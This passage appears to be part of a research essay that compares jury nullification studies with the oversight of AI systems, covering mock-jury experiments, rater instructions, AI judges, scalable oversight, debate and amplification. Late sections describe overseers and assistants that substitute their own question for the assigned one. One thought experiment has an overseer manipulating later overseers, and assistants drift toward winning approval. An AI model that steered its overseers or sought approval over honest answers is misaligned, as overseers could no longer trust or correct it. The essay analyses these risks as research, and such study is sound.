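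Diamond is also wary of telling jurors to consult their community. Suppose a man is on trial for murdering a doctor at an abortion clinic, and one juror regards abortion as murder. She might promise in good faith to follow the law, then hear the judge invite her to consider her conscience and her community. People tend to overestimate how many others in their own group agree with them, so she may feel that she speaks for many people outside the jury room and give less weight to the other eleven jurors. No experiment in Diamond's review tested this, but it is a good reason to leave the word "community" out of the instruction.

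### Whether permission lets bias in

In the Catonsville case, Sobeloff feared that jurors allowed to follow their consciences would follow their prejudices instead. Researchers, following *Dougherty*, call this outcome "chaos."

Niedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr (1999), in *Informing Jurors of Their Nullification Power*, looked for this in four experiments. In three of them, the defendant was a doctor who had broken the law by giving a patient blood not screened for HIV. A tornado had cut off the hospital, the patient needed a transfusion at once, and there was no other blood. The patient later died of AIDS. The researchers varied details that should not have affected the verdict, including the doctor's sex, nationality and rank.

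Jurors judged a female defendant more harshly than a male defendant who had done the same thing, and a junior doctor more harshly than the hospital's medical director. Remorse helped the junior doctor but hurt the director. These biases also appeared under the standard instructions.

The nullification instruction made jurors more lenient overall but left most of the biases unchanged. The exception was the bias about rank, which the instruction increased among individual jurors but not among juries that had deliberated. In the fourth experiment, about an assault outside a bar, mock jurors were more likely to think the defendant guilty if he had a Hispanic name, and the instruction did not reliably change this.

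These are the best results for Bazelon's side, but they don't rule out a modest increase in bias. Detecting whether an instruction changes the size of a bias usually takes many more participants than detecting the bias itself. Diamond also points out that none of the four experiments compared Black and white defendants, the comparison that most worries people who remember the acquittals of Emmett Till's killers.

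Later experiments were less reassuring. Horowitz, Kerr and colleagues (2006), in *Chaos in The Courtroom Reconsidered*, asked online participants to judge either a murder for profit or a mercy killing, and varied how likeable the victim seemed, which should have made no difference to the defendant's guilt. Jurors were more likely to acquit when the victim was unsympathetic, but only if they were deciding the mercy killing and had heard a nullification instruction.

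The information about the victim changed these jurors' emotional reactions and verdicts, but not how they processed the evidence. The earlier experiments had mostly varied details that jurors could take, rightly or wrongly, as evidence, such as a doctor's rank, which might suggest experience. A nullification instruction may have little effect on a bias that affects how jurors read the evidence, but encourage one that works through their feelings. If so, asking jurors or overseers to rate the evidence before they decide would catch only some of their biases.

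A follow-up, *Jury Nullification Instructions as Amplifiers of Bias*, added a warning telling some jurors not to confuse their feelings about an unfair law with feelings stirred up by irrelevant information. The warning did not help. Jurors who heard about nullification were again influenced by how sympathetic the victim was, while those with standard instructions were not. This time the effect was reversed, and they were more likely to convict the killer of an unsympathetic victim than the killer of a sympathetic one.

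A bias that changes direction is hard to interpret. Perhaps a nullification instruction makes verdicts depend on emotion in ways nobody can predict, which could fairly be called chaos, or perhaps one of the two results is a fluke. I would not rely on either direction until someone has repeated the experiment, but the failure of the warning is discouraging for anyone who hopes careful wording will let people follow their consciences without acting on their dislikes.

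Horowitz's early experiments had suggested that jurors used their power sensibly, and in 2008 he still thought most of the research supported that view. But he now wrote that the fear of chaos "appears to have some empirical support".

### Mercy killing and anger

Researchers often use mercy-killing cases because the law is clear and many people sympathise with the defendant. Scott, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *Juror Decision Making and Euthanasia*, asked 618 Americans online to judge a woman who had killed a hospital patient with severe burns and less than three months to live. A member of staff had seen her do it, and she had confessed. About half the participants read that they were "not permitted to change the law", and the others read an instruction much like Van Dyke's.

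Fifteen percent of participants voted to acquit under the strict instruction and 30% under the nullification instruction, so most people who read that they could acquit still convicted. When asked why, some of those who acquitted acknowledged that the evidence showed murder but said that the defendant had acted out of mercy and did not deserve punishment. They deliberately judged whether she deserved punishment instead of whether she had committed murder, and some evidently did so after reading an order not to.

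The doubling is the difference between permission and an explicit prohibition, so it doesn't show how much permission adds when a judge would otherwise have said nothing on the subject.

Verdicts also varied with how the patient died, although every version of the killing was legally murder. About 31% of participants acquitted when the woman had used a lethal injection, 25% when she had smothered him with a bag and 10% when she had struck him on the head. Participants were more lenient toward a wife than toward a friend or a doctor. A juror could treat the method as evidence of whether the motive was really mercy, so the differences between methods may reflect moral judgment as well as squeamishness.

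People who already approved of euthanasia responded more strongly to the nullification instruction. Peter-Hagene and Bottoms had found the same in a 2017 experiment about a doctor who had helped a patient die. Jurors who opposed euthanasia felt more anger, disgust and moral outrage towards the doctor, and these feelings helped explain why they convicted more often. The nullification instruction strengthened the link between jurors' views and their feelings. In some conditions, jurors also relied more on their own views if the researchers had made them angry about something unrelated to the trial.

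Peter-Hagene and Bottoms measured jurors' anger at the defendant, not at the law. Advocates tell stories of conscientious jurors who are angry that the law would punish a good man. In this experiment, the instruction also gave more influence to jurors who were angry at the defendant, much as it had with Horowitz's drunk driver.

They also found that 27 of the jurors who had received only the standard instructions, or 42%, later reported hearing that they should rely on their consciences, although the instructions had not said so. Perhaps these jurors picked up a hint, as Leventhal thought jurors could, or perhaps they assumed that this is what juries do. Either way, researchers and designers should check what people think their instructions were before describing an unexpected answer as disobedience.

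Personality may matter as well. Scott and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer, who found that highly authoritarian jurors relied much more than others on their own feelings once they knew about nullification. A person who defers to authority might well obey a judge who tells them to follow their conscience. Such a juror is following an instruction, so they do not pass Leventhal's test of feeling strongly enough to defy one. An AI overseer trained to be obedient could respond to permission in the same way.

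### Juries that change the facts to suit the outcome

Researchers can also repeat, on a small scale, the comparison that historians made with Old Bailey verdicts. In one experiment using the case of the doctor and the unscreened blood, Niedermeier and colleagues told some jurors that a conviction carried a $500 fine and others that it carried 25 years in prison. The evidence, the elements of the offence and the standard of proof were the same for both groups. Jurors were less likely to find the doctor guilty when the penalty was severe, even though it was hypothetical.

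This strengthens the case that jurors, and not just prosecutors or witnesses, changed their behaviour when Parliament abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes. But like the Old Bailey figures, it can't separate nullification from a demand for more proof. *What's in the Box?* (Yamamoto and Maeder, 2021), a more recent Canadian study, suggests that punishment can be on jurors' minds even when their question excludes it. In the study, 83 people read a murder case with an insanity defence and deliberated for 45 minutes. Those who generally favoured punishment made fewer remarks in support of the defence. But they held those attitudes before the study, so it can't show that thinking about punishment caused the difference.

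The clearest experimental case of jurors bending facts is a civil claim used in research by Sommer and colleagues, which Horowitz and colleagues describe. A man sued a car maker for a million dollars after a defective fuel filter exploded and killed his wife. The company had recalled the car and repeatedly tried and failed to arrange a replacement, so both sides were partly to blame. Some juries were allowed to reduce the damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the blame. They put that share at about 40% on average, and none found the claimant's side blameless.

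Other juries had to judge the same accident under a harsher rule, which gave nothing to a claimant with any share of the blame. These juries put the claimant's share at 26% on average, and 45% of them said it was zero. Many thought the rule unfair and gave a false answer about blame to avoid its result, as Mary Rice's jury had done with the price of a watch.

More than half of the juries that admitted the claimant was partly to blame awarded damages anyway. They also broke the rule, but a judge could see this by comparing their two answers, and their finding about blame was still usable. The juries that reported no blame gave consistent but wrong answers. Someone who audits an amplification system by looking for contradictions would catch the first, more honest kind of disobedience but miss the second.

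In their discussions, these juries concentrated on evidence that favoured the outcome they wanted and ignored evidence that made it harder to justify. In nearly every case, one juror had said aloud that the rule was unfair. The researchers did not place such jurors on juries at random, so we can't tell whether that juror persuaded the others or only said what they were already thinking. When a rule was too generous to the claimant, juries bent it against the claimant, so sympathy for a grieving husband was not the whole explanation.

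### Telling jurors to ignore what they have heard

Judges rarely invite jurors to nullify, but they often tell them to ignore something a witness should not have said. A juror who uses the forbidden information answers a wider question than the one assigned. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago tested such an instruction on mock jurors who heard that a defendant had insurance. Jurors whom the judge told to disregard the insurance awarded more money than those who heard about it without any objection.

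The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported a similar failure in a study by the political scientist Jonathan Casper. His jurors decided whether to award punitive damages to people who had sued the police over an illegal search. They awarded damages over 65% of the time when the search had found nothing or they did not know the result. When they knew it had uncovered wrongdoing, they awarded damages 52% of the time, even when a judge had told them to ignore what the police found.

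Either result could mean that jurors cannot put information out of their minds or that they choose not to. Kassin and Sommers found a way to separate these explanations in 1997. Their mock jurors heard a wiretap that incriminated the defendant, and the judge then ruled it inadmissible. Some jurors learned that the recording was unreliable, and others learned that the police had obtained it illegally. The second group convicted more often.

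If jurors could not forget the tape, the judge's reason should have made little difference. So at least some of those who used the illegal tape probably could have set it aside. They may have thought, consciously or not, that the tape showed who was guilty and that police misconduct was no reason to let a guilty man go. Horowitz and colleagues treat this as a mild form of nullification, because the jurors seem to have rejected a rule they considered unfair in the case before them.

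The judge gave a reason for the restriction in both versions, so giving a reason was not enough to make jurors follow it. The explanation worked when it showed that the forbidden information would lead jurors to a wrong answer about guilt, which they already wanted to avoid. That the police broke the law is a good reason for excluding the tape, but it has a different purpose, and jurors might accept it and still want to convict. The restrictions on the JP Morgan and Filton jurors were more like this, because a juror who thought the case was really about climate change or Gaza had no reason of his own to ignore that issue.

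A designer who tells an AI overseer to ignore something should therefore expect better compliance when the reason given is "this figure comes from a broken sensor" than when it is "this is outside your remit". If the real reason is a division of labour, it might help to say who will consider the excluded matter, so that the overseer need not let it affect its own answer. None of these experiments tested that, and jurors differ from assistants in an amplification system because they often know that nobody else will consider what they are told to ignore.

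Later evidence partly supports the emphasis on reasons. Steblay and colleagues reviewed more than 40 studies in 2006 and found that orders to disregard evidence tend to fail, particularly when the judge does not explain them. Sklansky (2015) thinks that such orders probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than others, and that lawyers have become too cynical about them. Kassin and Sommers's experiment fits this view and the pessimistic one equally well.

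A recent attempt to improve these orders shows how hard it is to get a clear result. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) gave mock jurors a case about a killing in a bar fight, in which they heard about an old conviction that they were not supposed to consider. The researchers tried four remedies: the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones, the defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction, jurors promised at the start to ignore anything inadmissible, or jurors gave advice on how future jurors could ignore it.

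Among 322 people, none of the four remedies, including the explanation, worked by itself. Only the combination of all four had a significant effect, with acquittals rising from about 48% to 60%. But the researchers tested 15 separate effects, and 15 independent tests at the usual threshold would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false alarm. They therefore needed the second experiment, with 624 new people, to confirm the result.

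The experiment gave weak confirmation at best. The four groups did not differ reliably overall, and the full package beat an ordinary order to disregard only under a test for a change in the predicted direction. Jurors who heard about the old conviction without any objection convicted at nearly the same rate as those who never heard about it. If the forbidden evidence had no effect in this case, the experiment could not show whether an order to disregard it would have removed an effect. The experiment also does not contradict Kassin and Sommers on explanations, because "too old to be very relevant" is a much weaker reason than "unreliable".

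People sometimes follow a rule against their own belief. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom* (2025), 13 mock jurors sat on four small juries, and ten of them thought the defendant was guilty. Two of the juries nevertheless acquitted for lack of proof, including one whose members all thought she was guilty. One member of that jury said they "went against our actually natural instincts". The sample is tiny, but these jurors separated what they believed from what the prosecution had proved, as their assigned question required.

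### Hypothetical stakes and missing deliberations

The verdicts in these experiments have no real consequences for a defendant or a victim's family, which could bias the results either way. A mock juror might convict a sympathetic nurse more readily because she won't really be punished, or acquit her more readily because no judge is there to disapprove. The effect of an instruction may also depend on such stakes, so an instruction that doubles acquittals online may not double them in court.

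Scott and colleagues paid their participants a dollar each, and participants took just under 16 minutes on average. *Intimate partner rape* (2026), a recent mock-jury study of rape trials, lists written case summaries and unrepresentative student samples among the method's usual weaknesses. It notes that people have sometimes blamed a victim less when they watched a trial on video than when they read about it. The reliance on students may matter less than it seems. Niedermeier and colleagues used students in some experiments and people from jury rolls in others, and the results were broadly consistent. A review cited by Scott and colleagues also found no significant difference between the verdicts of students and other adults.

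The lack of deliberation worries me more. Many of the later participants decided alone, and a modest change in individual votes can have a large effect on juries. Using Scott's figures, if 15% of people favoured acquittal and jurors never changed their minds, about 26% of twelve-person juries would contain the three people needed to block an English ten-to-two conviction. If 30% favoured acquittal, about 75% would. Real jurors do change their minds, and a lone dissenter often gives in, so these figures only show how badly one could misjudge the effect on verdicts by looking at individual votes.

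Experiments on deliberation have produced conflicting results about its effect on bias. In a 2003 study of mercy killing by Meissner and colleagues, jurors who had heard a nullification instruction relied less on their own views about euthanasia after discussing the case. Horowitz and colleagues report research in which juries were usually more biased than individuals, except where nearly everyone or nearly no one would convict. Discussion can correct a minority's view, but it seems less likely to correct one that most jurors share. Adding more AI overseers of the same kind might likewise fail to correct a bias they have in common.

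Researchers also choose cases in which jurors' consciences are likely to conflict with the law. That makes sense for measuring the effect of an instruction, but the share of mock jurors who acquit a mercy killer is almost no guide to how often real juries nullify. Most trials concern theft, drugs or violence, and their defendants are less sympathetic.

Researchers also exclude some participants' answers. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study of verdict procedures, recruited 300 people for 58 juries but analysed only 220 people on 49 juries. It excluded two whole juries because several members had been disruptive, for example by sleeping or refusing to deliberate. Those exclusions were reasonable for a study of procedures. But in an experiment on conscience, or a trial run of AI overseers, the participants who refuse to take part may be the ones who object most strongly to the question, so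 excluding them before counting would be a mistake.

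## Studies of human raters and AI judges

Developers of AI systems need large numbers of small judgments, such as whether a comment breaks a forum's rules or which of two answers is better. Paid human raters used to supply most of these judgments. Many now come from AI judges, which are language models that grade answers by stated criteria. Like a juror, a rater or AI judge answers a question that somebody else chose. Raters are easier to study than jurors because researchers can give many raters the same item under different instructions.

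### Facts and rule violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it is safe to ask people which forbidden features are present and let a computer work out whether a rule has been broken. The study used four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a set of rules for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 online workers judge every one under each of two sets of instructions.

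Some workers never saw the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. Other workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

The factual questions led to more findings of violation in all four settings, although the two methods should logically agree. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and under 8 points for clothing and comments. It was widest where people found the facts debatable. The two methods gave reliably different results for 63% of the meals whose features the workers often disagreed about.

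The gap remained when workers answering the factual questions learned the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues think that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong accusation is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong description. Carelessness may also explain part of the gap. Workers who answered three questions had three chances to say yes by mistake, and if they did so for 5% of absent features, about 14% of harmless items would count as violations. Workers who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the whole gap. But they picked those features after giving a verdict, to justify it, so the two groups' reports aren't directly comparable.

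It is impossible to tell from this experiment whether any worker departed from the assigned question. The two groups were asked different questions, and everyone may have answered sincerely. A worker who hesitated over whether a dog was "large" might have called it small to spare the owner, much as Mary Rice's jury undervalued a watch, or might have applied a stricter standard for "large" because more depended on the answer.

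The result gives some experimental support to the First Circuit's worry about step-by-step questions, since a chain of factual answers led to the condemnation of items that people would have let off if asked directly. But an older study by Simon and Mahan, which Balagopalan and colleagues cite, found that mock jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act.

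The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and compared their output with people's direct judgments of violation. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and flagged too many violations. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For online comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by about 5.5%, while using a larger model improved it by about 2%.

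Röttger and colleagues had earlier drawn a different distinction, between asking raters for their own view of whether a comment is hateful and asking them to apply a platform's detailed guideline. The developer wants personal opinions in the first case, but in the second they depart from the assigned question. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that raters given either instruction are still asked to describe the comment, not to judge whether somebody broke a rule.

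Developers rarely disclose which instructions their raters received, so someone who finds strong disagreement in an old set of labels often can't tell whether the raters ignored a guideline or never had one.

This work was done when developers mostly trained small classifiers on human labels. Researchers now study whether people can check an AI that knows more than they do, and whether AI judges can replace human raters.

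### Checking an AI's answer

Scalable oversight refers to methods, including amplification, that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple versions with human judges.

In the larger experiment, 106 freelancers based in Britain each worked through 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which answer was right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

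GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who had the research questions scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer whenever they found support for any of its claims. If so, participants who were supposed to decide whether the answer was right instead answered the easier question of whether they could find something to back it up. This substitution was probably unintentional, because the same thing happened among participants who earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer.

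Some of their deference was sensible, though. For a person who knows no Lojban but knows that the AI is usually right, agreeing with it is about the most accurate way they have to answer the assigned question. But it is useless as oversight, because the overseer contributes nothing of their own.

In a smaller experiment, 192 people questioned an older model before answering. They scored 71%, while the model alone scored 75%. Participants who had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

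Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution in *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the same work, that their results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Amplification would give the overseer much more help than a list of research questions does.

### Overseers who rely on what they already know

An overseer can also give the AI's help too little weight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought cross-examining the model had helped.

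Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, in 399 attempts at factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who sent no messages did best. This is consistent with people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said.

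Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people talk for longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. But the pattern was absent from a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so we would expect no pattern there if prior knowledge explained it in the factual questions.

If participants used this strategy, they probably did so deliberately, but they did not disobey anyone. Their task was to find the right answer, and they were free to use what they knew. Vaughan thought that seventeenth-century jurors could likewise use their knowledge of the neighbourhood. But the researchers wanted to learn whether people can evaluate a model's claims, and they may have measured how often people could answer without doing so.

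A similar doubt affects research on debate, a method in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Engels and colleagues found that more capable AI judges picked correctly more often, while more capable debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that the better judges may have already known the answers. A judge that ignores the debate and answers from memory will look excellent until it is given a question it can't answer alone. The verdicts don't show whether a judge used the debate or its memory, so these results can't be classified either.

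Khan and colleagues had an AI adviser argue to judges for an answer that was right half the time. The stronger the adviser was, the more often judges agreed with it, and the less accurate they became. The judges were supposed to decide which answer was true, but they seem to have decided whether the argument was convincing, most likely without noticing the difference.

### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

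AI judges usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how far judges' overall verdicts followed from the criteria in their instructions. The judges compared pairs of answers to questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a popular test of 500 difficult queries. For each pair, the judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each should count for that kind of question, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

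Feuer and colleagues tried to predict the verdicts from the scores with a formula:

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The weights b₀ to b₅ are the values that minimize the errors across all of a judge's verdicts. A more flexible version also allows for combinations of scores, such as when a judge counts style only if an answer is correct. If a judge always based its verdicts on the same weighting of the five scores, the formula would predict them almost perfectly. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts neither version could predict.

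| AI judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

These figures don't show that the judges ignored their rubric in 26% or 90% of cases, because the instructions told them to adjust the weights to the type of question, while the formula assumes fixed weights. A judge that gave the most weight to safety in medical questions and to style in poems would be following its instructions, but the formula would count the variation as unexplained, just as it would count random inconsistency. The study therefore can't distinguish judges that followed their instructions from judges that were inconsistent or answered a different question. All four models it tested are also weak by the standards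 of late 2026.

A low figure doesn't prove obedience either, because a judge could form a general impression of which answer was better and then choose five scores to match. Scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, which suggests that judges may have done this. Mock juries in the fuel-filter case did something similar with their findings about blame.

The judges also gave conciseness almost no weight in their overall verdicts, although it was one of the five criteria. Users of the benchmark would not notice these inconsistencies, because the benchmark converts the verdicts into a ranking of models. After that conversion, the formula explained nearly all the variation.

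AI judges may sometimes misinterpret the question they are assigned. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of AI judges, cites work by Hu and colleagues in which judges often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. An AI judge that misinterprets "relevance" resembles a juror who has misunderstood the court's instructions, and a clearer definition might help it.

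### Single requirements in 2026

More recent work has tested stronger models on narrower questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 2,458 yes-or-no questions, each about whether a research report or a record of an AI's programming work met one stated requirement. Human annotators had already determined the correct answers.

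The score averages a judge's accuracy on requirements the work met and on those it did not, so a judge that always said yes would get 50%. The best model scored 94.7% on research reports, and another scored 89.4% on programming. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, but these figures overstate their accuracy because their own labels helped determine the correct answers. So on narrow, clear requirements, the best AI judges of early 2026 kept to the question about as well as trained people did.

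The judges mostly made two kinds of mistakes. Some accepted work that met only part of a requirement, while others demanded things the requirement did not mention.

A few mistakes look more like a jury answering its preferred question. In one, everything the user saw was required to be in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English response because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually sensible, but the judge was supposed to apply a different rule.

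In another example, which Peng and colleagues simplified from a real case, a programming assistant had secret instructions not to reveal passwords or mention the instructions themselves. It refused to reveal a password but told the user about the secret rule. The AI judge had to say whether the assistant had kept its instructions secret. The judge said yes because the assistant had protected the password, so it seems to have answered whether the assistant behaved well instead of the question it was given.

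It is impossible to say whether either judge deliberately substituted its question. Unlike a jury, both gave reasons, and those reasons addressed a different question from the one assigned. But an AI's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, and a judge that had lost track of the requirement might have given the same reasons.

Asking the same judge several times can separate random errors from consistent ones. If a judge gives the right answer 80% of the time, a majority of three independent attempts will be right about 90% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 35% of the time. Peng and colleagues saw both effects in one model's judgments of programming work. Voting made the model nearly perfect on the four-fifths of requirements that it usually got right. On the rest, its accuracy fell from about 10% with one vote to about 4% with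 five. An error that survives repetition isn't chance, though it could still be an honest misreading.

The models made largely different mistakes. Among three of the best, an average of 16% of errors overlapped on research reports and 21% on programming. A mixed panel should therefore catch more errors than several copies of one judge.

Instructions to be strict had mixed effects. A prompt telling judges to say yes only if the work explicitly and completely met the requirement raised one weaker model's score on programming by 12 points and lowered a stronger model's by 9. Asking about four or five requirements in a single request made every model tested on programming less accurate, often by more than 10 points.

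The design of the question can also change how lenient a judge is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared ten models that marked answers as right or wrong. More detailed instructions reduced leniency by 29 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56 points. Accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the judges wrongly passed fewer answers but wrongly failed more. A lenient AI judge, like a lenient jury, may be applying a different standard rather than trying to spare anyone.

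Some AI judges respond to features of the rubric that should carry no meaning. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), AI judges changed their scores when researchers renumbered the levels of a rubric but kept the descriptions the same. This is a very simple kind of unintended substitution, because the judges responded partly to whether a number was high or low and neglected what it stood for. When grading summaries, six of the seven judges had the most trouble with coherence or relevance and the least with consistency, perhaps because they could check consistency against an external reference.

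*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a rubric's wording may contain clues to the verdict even without the answer under review. Judges may have learned to associate certain phrases with certain verdicts. But some requirements are harder to meet than others, so a reader who saw only the requirement "cites three peer-reviewed trials" could reasonably guess that most answers fail it.

Agreement with human raters doesn't settle whether a judge answered its assigned question, because the raters may have answered the same wrong question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors that used only the surface form of answers. They matched 55 to 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67% of the human votes in one well-known set. Longer and tidier answers may often be better, so some of this agreement may be legitimate. Chen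 and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change it when a small edit alters that quality.

### Models and judges decide the same case

The rubric studies mostly involve mundane requirements. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) examined something closer to a jury's temptation to disregard the law. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn.

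The case was an appeal by a general convicted of helping another army commit war crimes. The main legal issue was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some participants received an earlier decision that required this proof, and others received one that did not. The researchers also varied the general's character, which had no bearing on the legal issue. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

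The judges tended to favour the sympathetic general and gave the earlier decision less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the earlier decision and disregarded the general's character, as law students had done in a previous experiment. Posner and Saran instructed GPT-4o to decide as federal judges really do, but it still didn't behave like them.

The judges' departure is impossible to classify because judges who reasoned differently would have reached the same decision. One might have knowingly stretched the law for a man who had tried to make amends, while another might have liked him and sincerely found his lawyers' reading of the law more convincing.

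*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case. A passenger in a car accident was owed $750,000 for pain and suffering, and the only issue was whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped such payments at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. In some versions the court had to use the law of the state where the accident happened, and in others the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the one where both people lived.

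GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally expected state every time. The 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Sympathy for either party did not explain the judges' choices, so the result is weak evidence that they were following their conscience. The "most significant relationship" test also leaves room for discretion, so a judge who used that discretion differently from the researchers was not breaking a rule.

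GPT-5's perfect score is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to answer only its assigned question. Posner and Saran are less sure that GPT-5 would make a good judge, because judges' departures from the letter of the law may help the law develop and keep public support. The experiments also gave the model only mild reasons to depart from the assigned question, such as a general's remorse, so they don't show whether it would still answer if it considered the answer's likely use seriously wrong.

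### Simulated jurors

JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases, suggests a different picture of how closely models follow the law. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models decide these cases as jurors with political views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, producing about 432,000 verdicts. Each model decided every case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant, and the severity of each verdict was measured on a scale from 0 to 15.

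The statement usually made no difference to the verdict, but in 15 of the 20 models it made verdicts slightly harsher on average, sometimes because the simulated juror treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Jurors with conservative profiles were harsher than those with liberal ones. Most models became more lenient after the statement when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. One simulated juror wrote that "as a mother" she felt deep compassion and found the defendant credible.

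A human juror who reasoned this way might be substituting affection for evidence. But the model was instructed to play a particular person, so an answer coloured by that person's sympathies may be what it was asked for. It was also instructed to make a reasonable jury-style decision, and the instructions didn't specify where the character's bias should stop. It is therefore impossible to tell whether these verdicts depart from the assigned question. Some defendants' statements also contained relevant information, such as a threat that might excuse the act, and changing a verdict in response to such information is part of a juror's job.

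Wu's results probably differ from Posner and Saran's because Wu gave the models political identities and chose cases without a clear answer. On average, only about 65% of the verdicts in a case matched the most common one. Assigned values may affect verdicts more in close cases, as Kalven and Zeisel thought human jurors' values did. But JuryBench has no matching set of clear cases to test this, and its jurors never deliberated.

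An overseer that applies the law perfectly in one experiment might therefore behave quite differently when given a harder case or another role. Researchers would need to test it with the instructions and kind of question it will actually receive.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how often overseers in an amplification system depart from the assigned question for reasons of conscience. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues come closest because people checked an AI's answers, but translating into Lojban gives people no moral reason to answer falsely. Christiano and colleagues' original experiments had no human overseers.

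Another limitation of the studies of AI judges is that they count an answer as a departure if it differs from a reference answer or a formula's prediction, and most give the judge no way to object. An overseer that thinks the question is wrong can only answer it, answer a different question as if it were the assigned one, or produce something the researchers count as a failure. To test whether overseers change their answers out of conscience, researchers could attach different consequences to the same factual question, as the Old Bailey reforms did, and let overseers refuse openly. If the answers changed, the researchers would still have to find out whether the overseers knew why they had changed them.

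## What a changed question does inside an amplification system

Since amplification was new, people have argued about what would happen if its overseers changed their questions.

### Armstrong's objection

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong (2018) imagined being the human overseer partway through the process. This overseer is fairly happy with his own judgment but less happy about whoever will oversee the more powerful assistants later, who may be other people or himself after those assistants have changed his mind.

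He therefore decides to steer his successors. He asks his assistants what wording will win over a later overseer, which tasks to rush and which to delay, and how to work out the whole project from the small part he can see. He can try these methods on himself first. Distillation then trains the next assistant on this work, so it learns to manipulate people towards a goal that nobody assigned.

A zealot might bend his answers to protect a religion or a political tribe. But Armstrong thought a decent person might do it too, and that it could even be "the moral and upstanding thing to do". Ponting's jurors could decide only one man's case, and the next jury was free to convict. The imagined overseer's deliberate substitution is more ambitious than nullification, because he bends his answers knowing that later systems will learn from them.

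Without anybody objecting, assistants could also drift from answering which plan is best to answering which plan the human will accept. If the human runs several copies and stops them as soon as one produces a plan he likes, distillation favours whatever wins his approval fastest. Armstrong expected that after a few more rounds the assistants would be extremely good at winning approval, and that the human would have no honest tools left for noticing the change.

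Both cases are thought experiments, and Armstrong said designers could easily patch them. He worried more about cases nobody had thought of yet, because patching a system until you run out of ideas doesn't show that it is safe.

One commenter on the essay, who had been working with Ought, an organisation that studied how people split up tasks, argued that because the scheme divides work into pieces people can understand, investigators could look inside and find where a problem began. They could also isolate the moral questions and test those most thoroughly. But this could miss overseers who act on their values when answering factual questions, as Mary Rice's jurors did when the judge asked them the price of a watch.

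### An overseer who tries to be helpful

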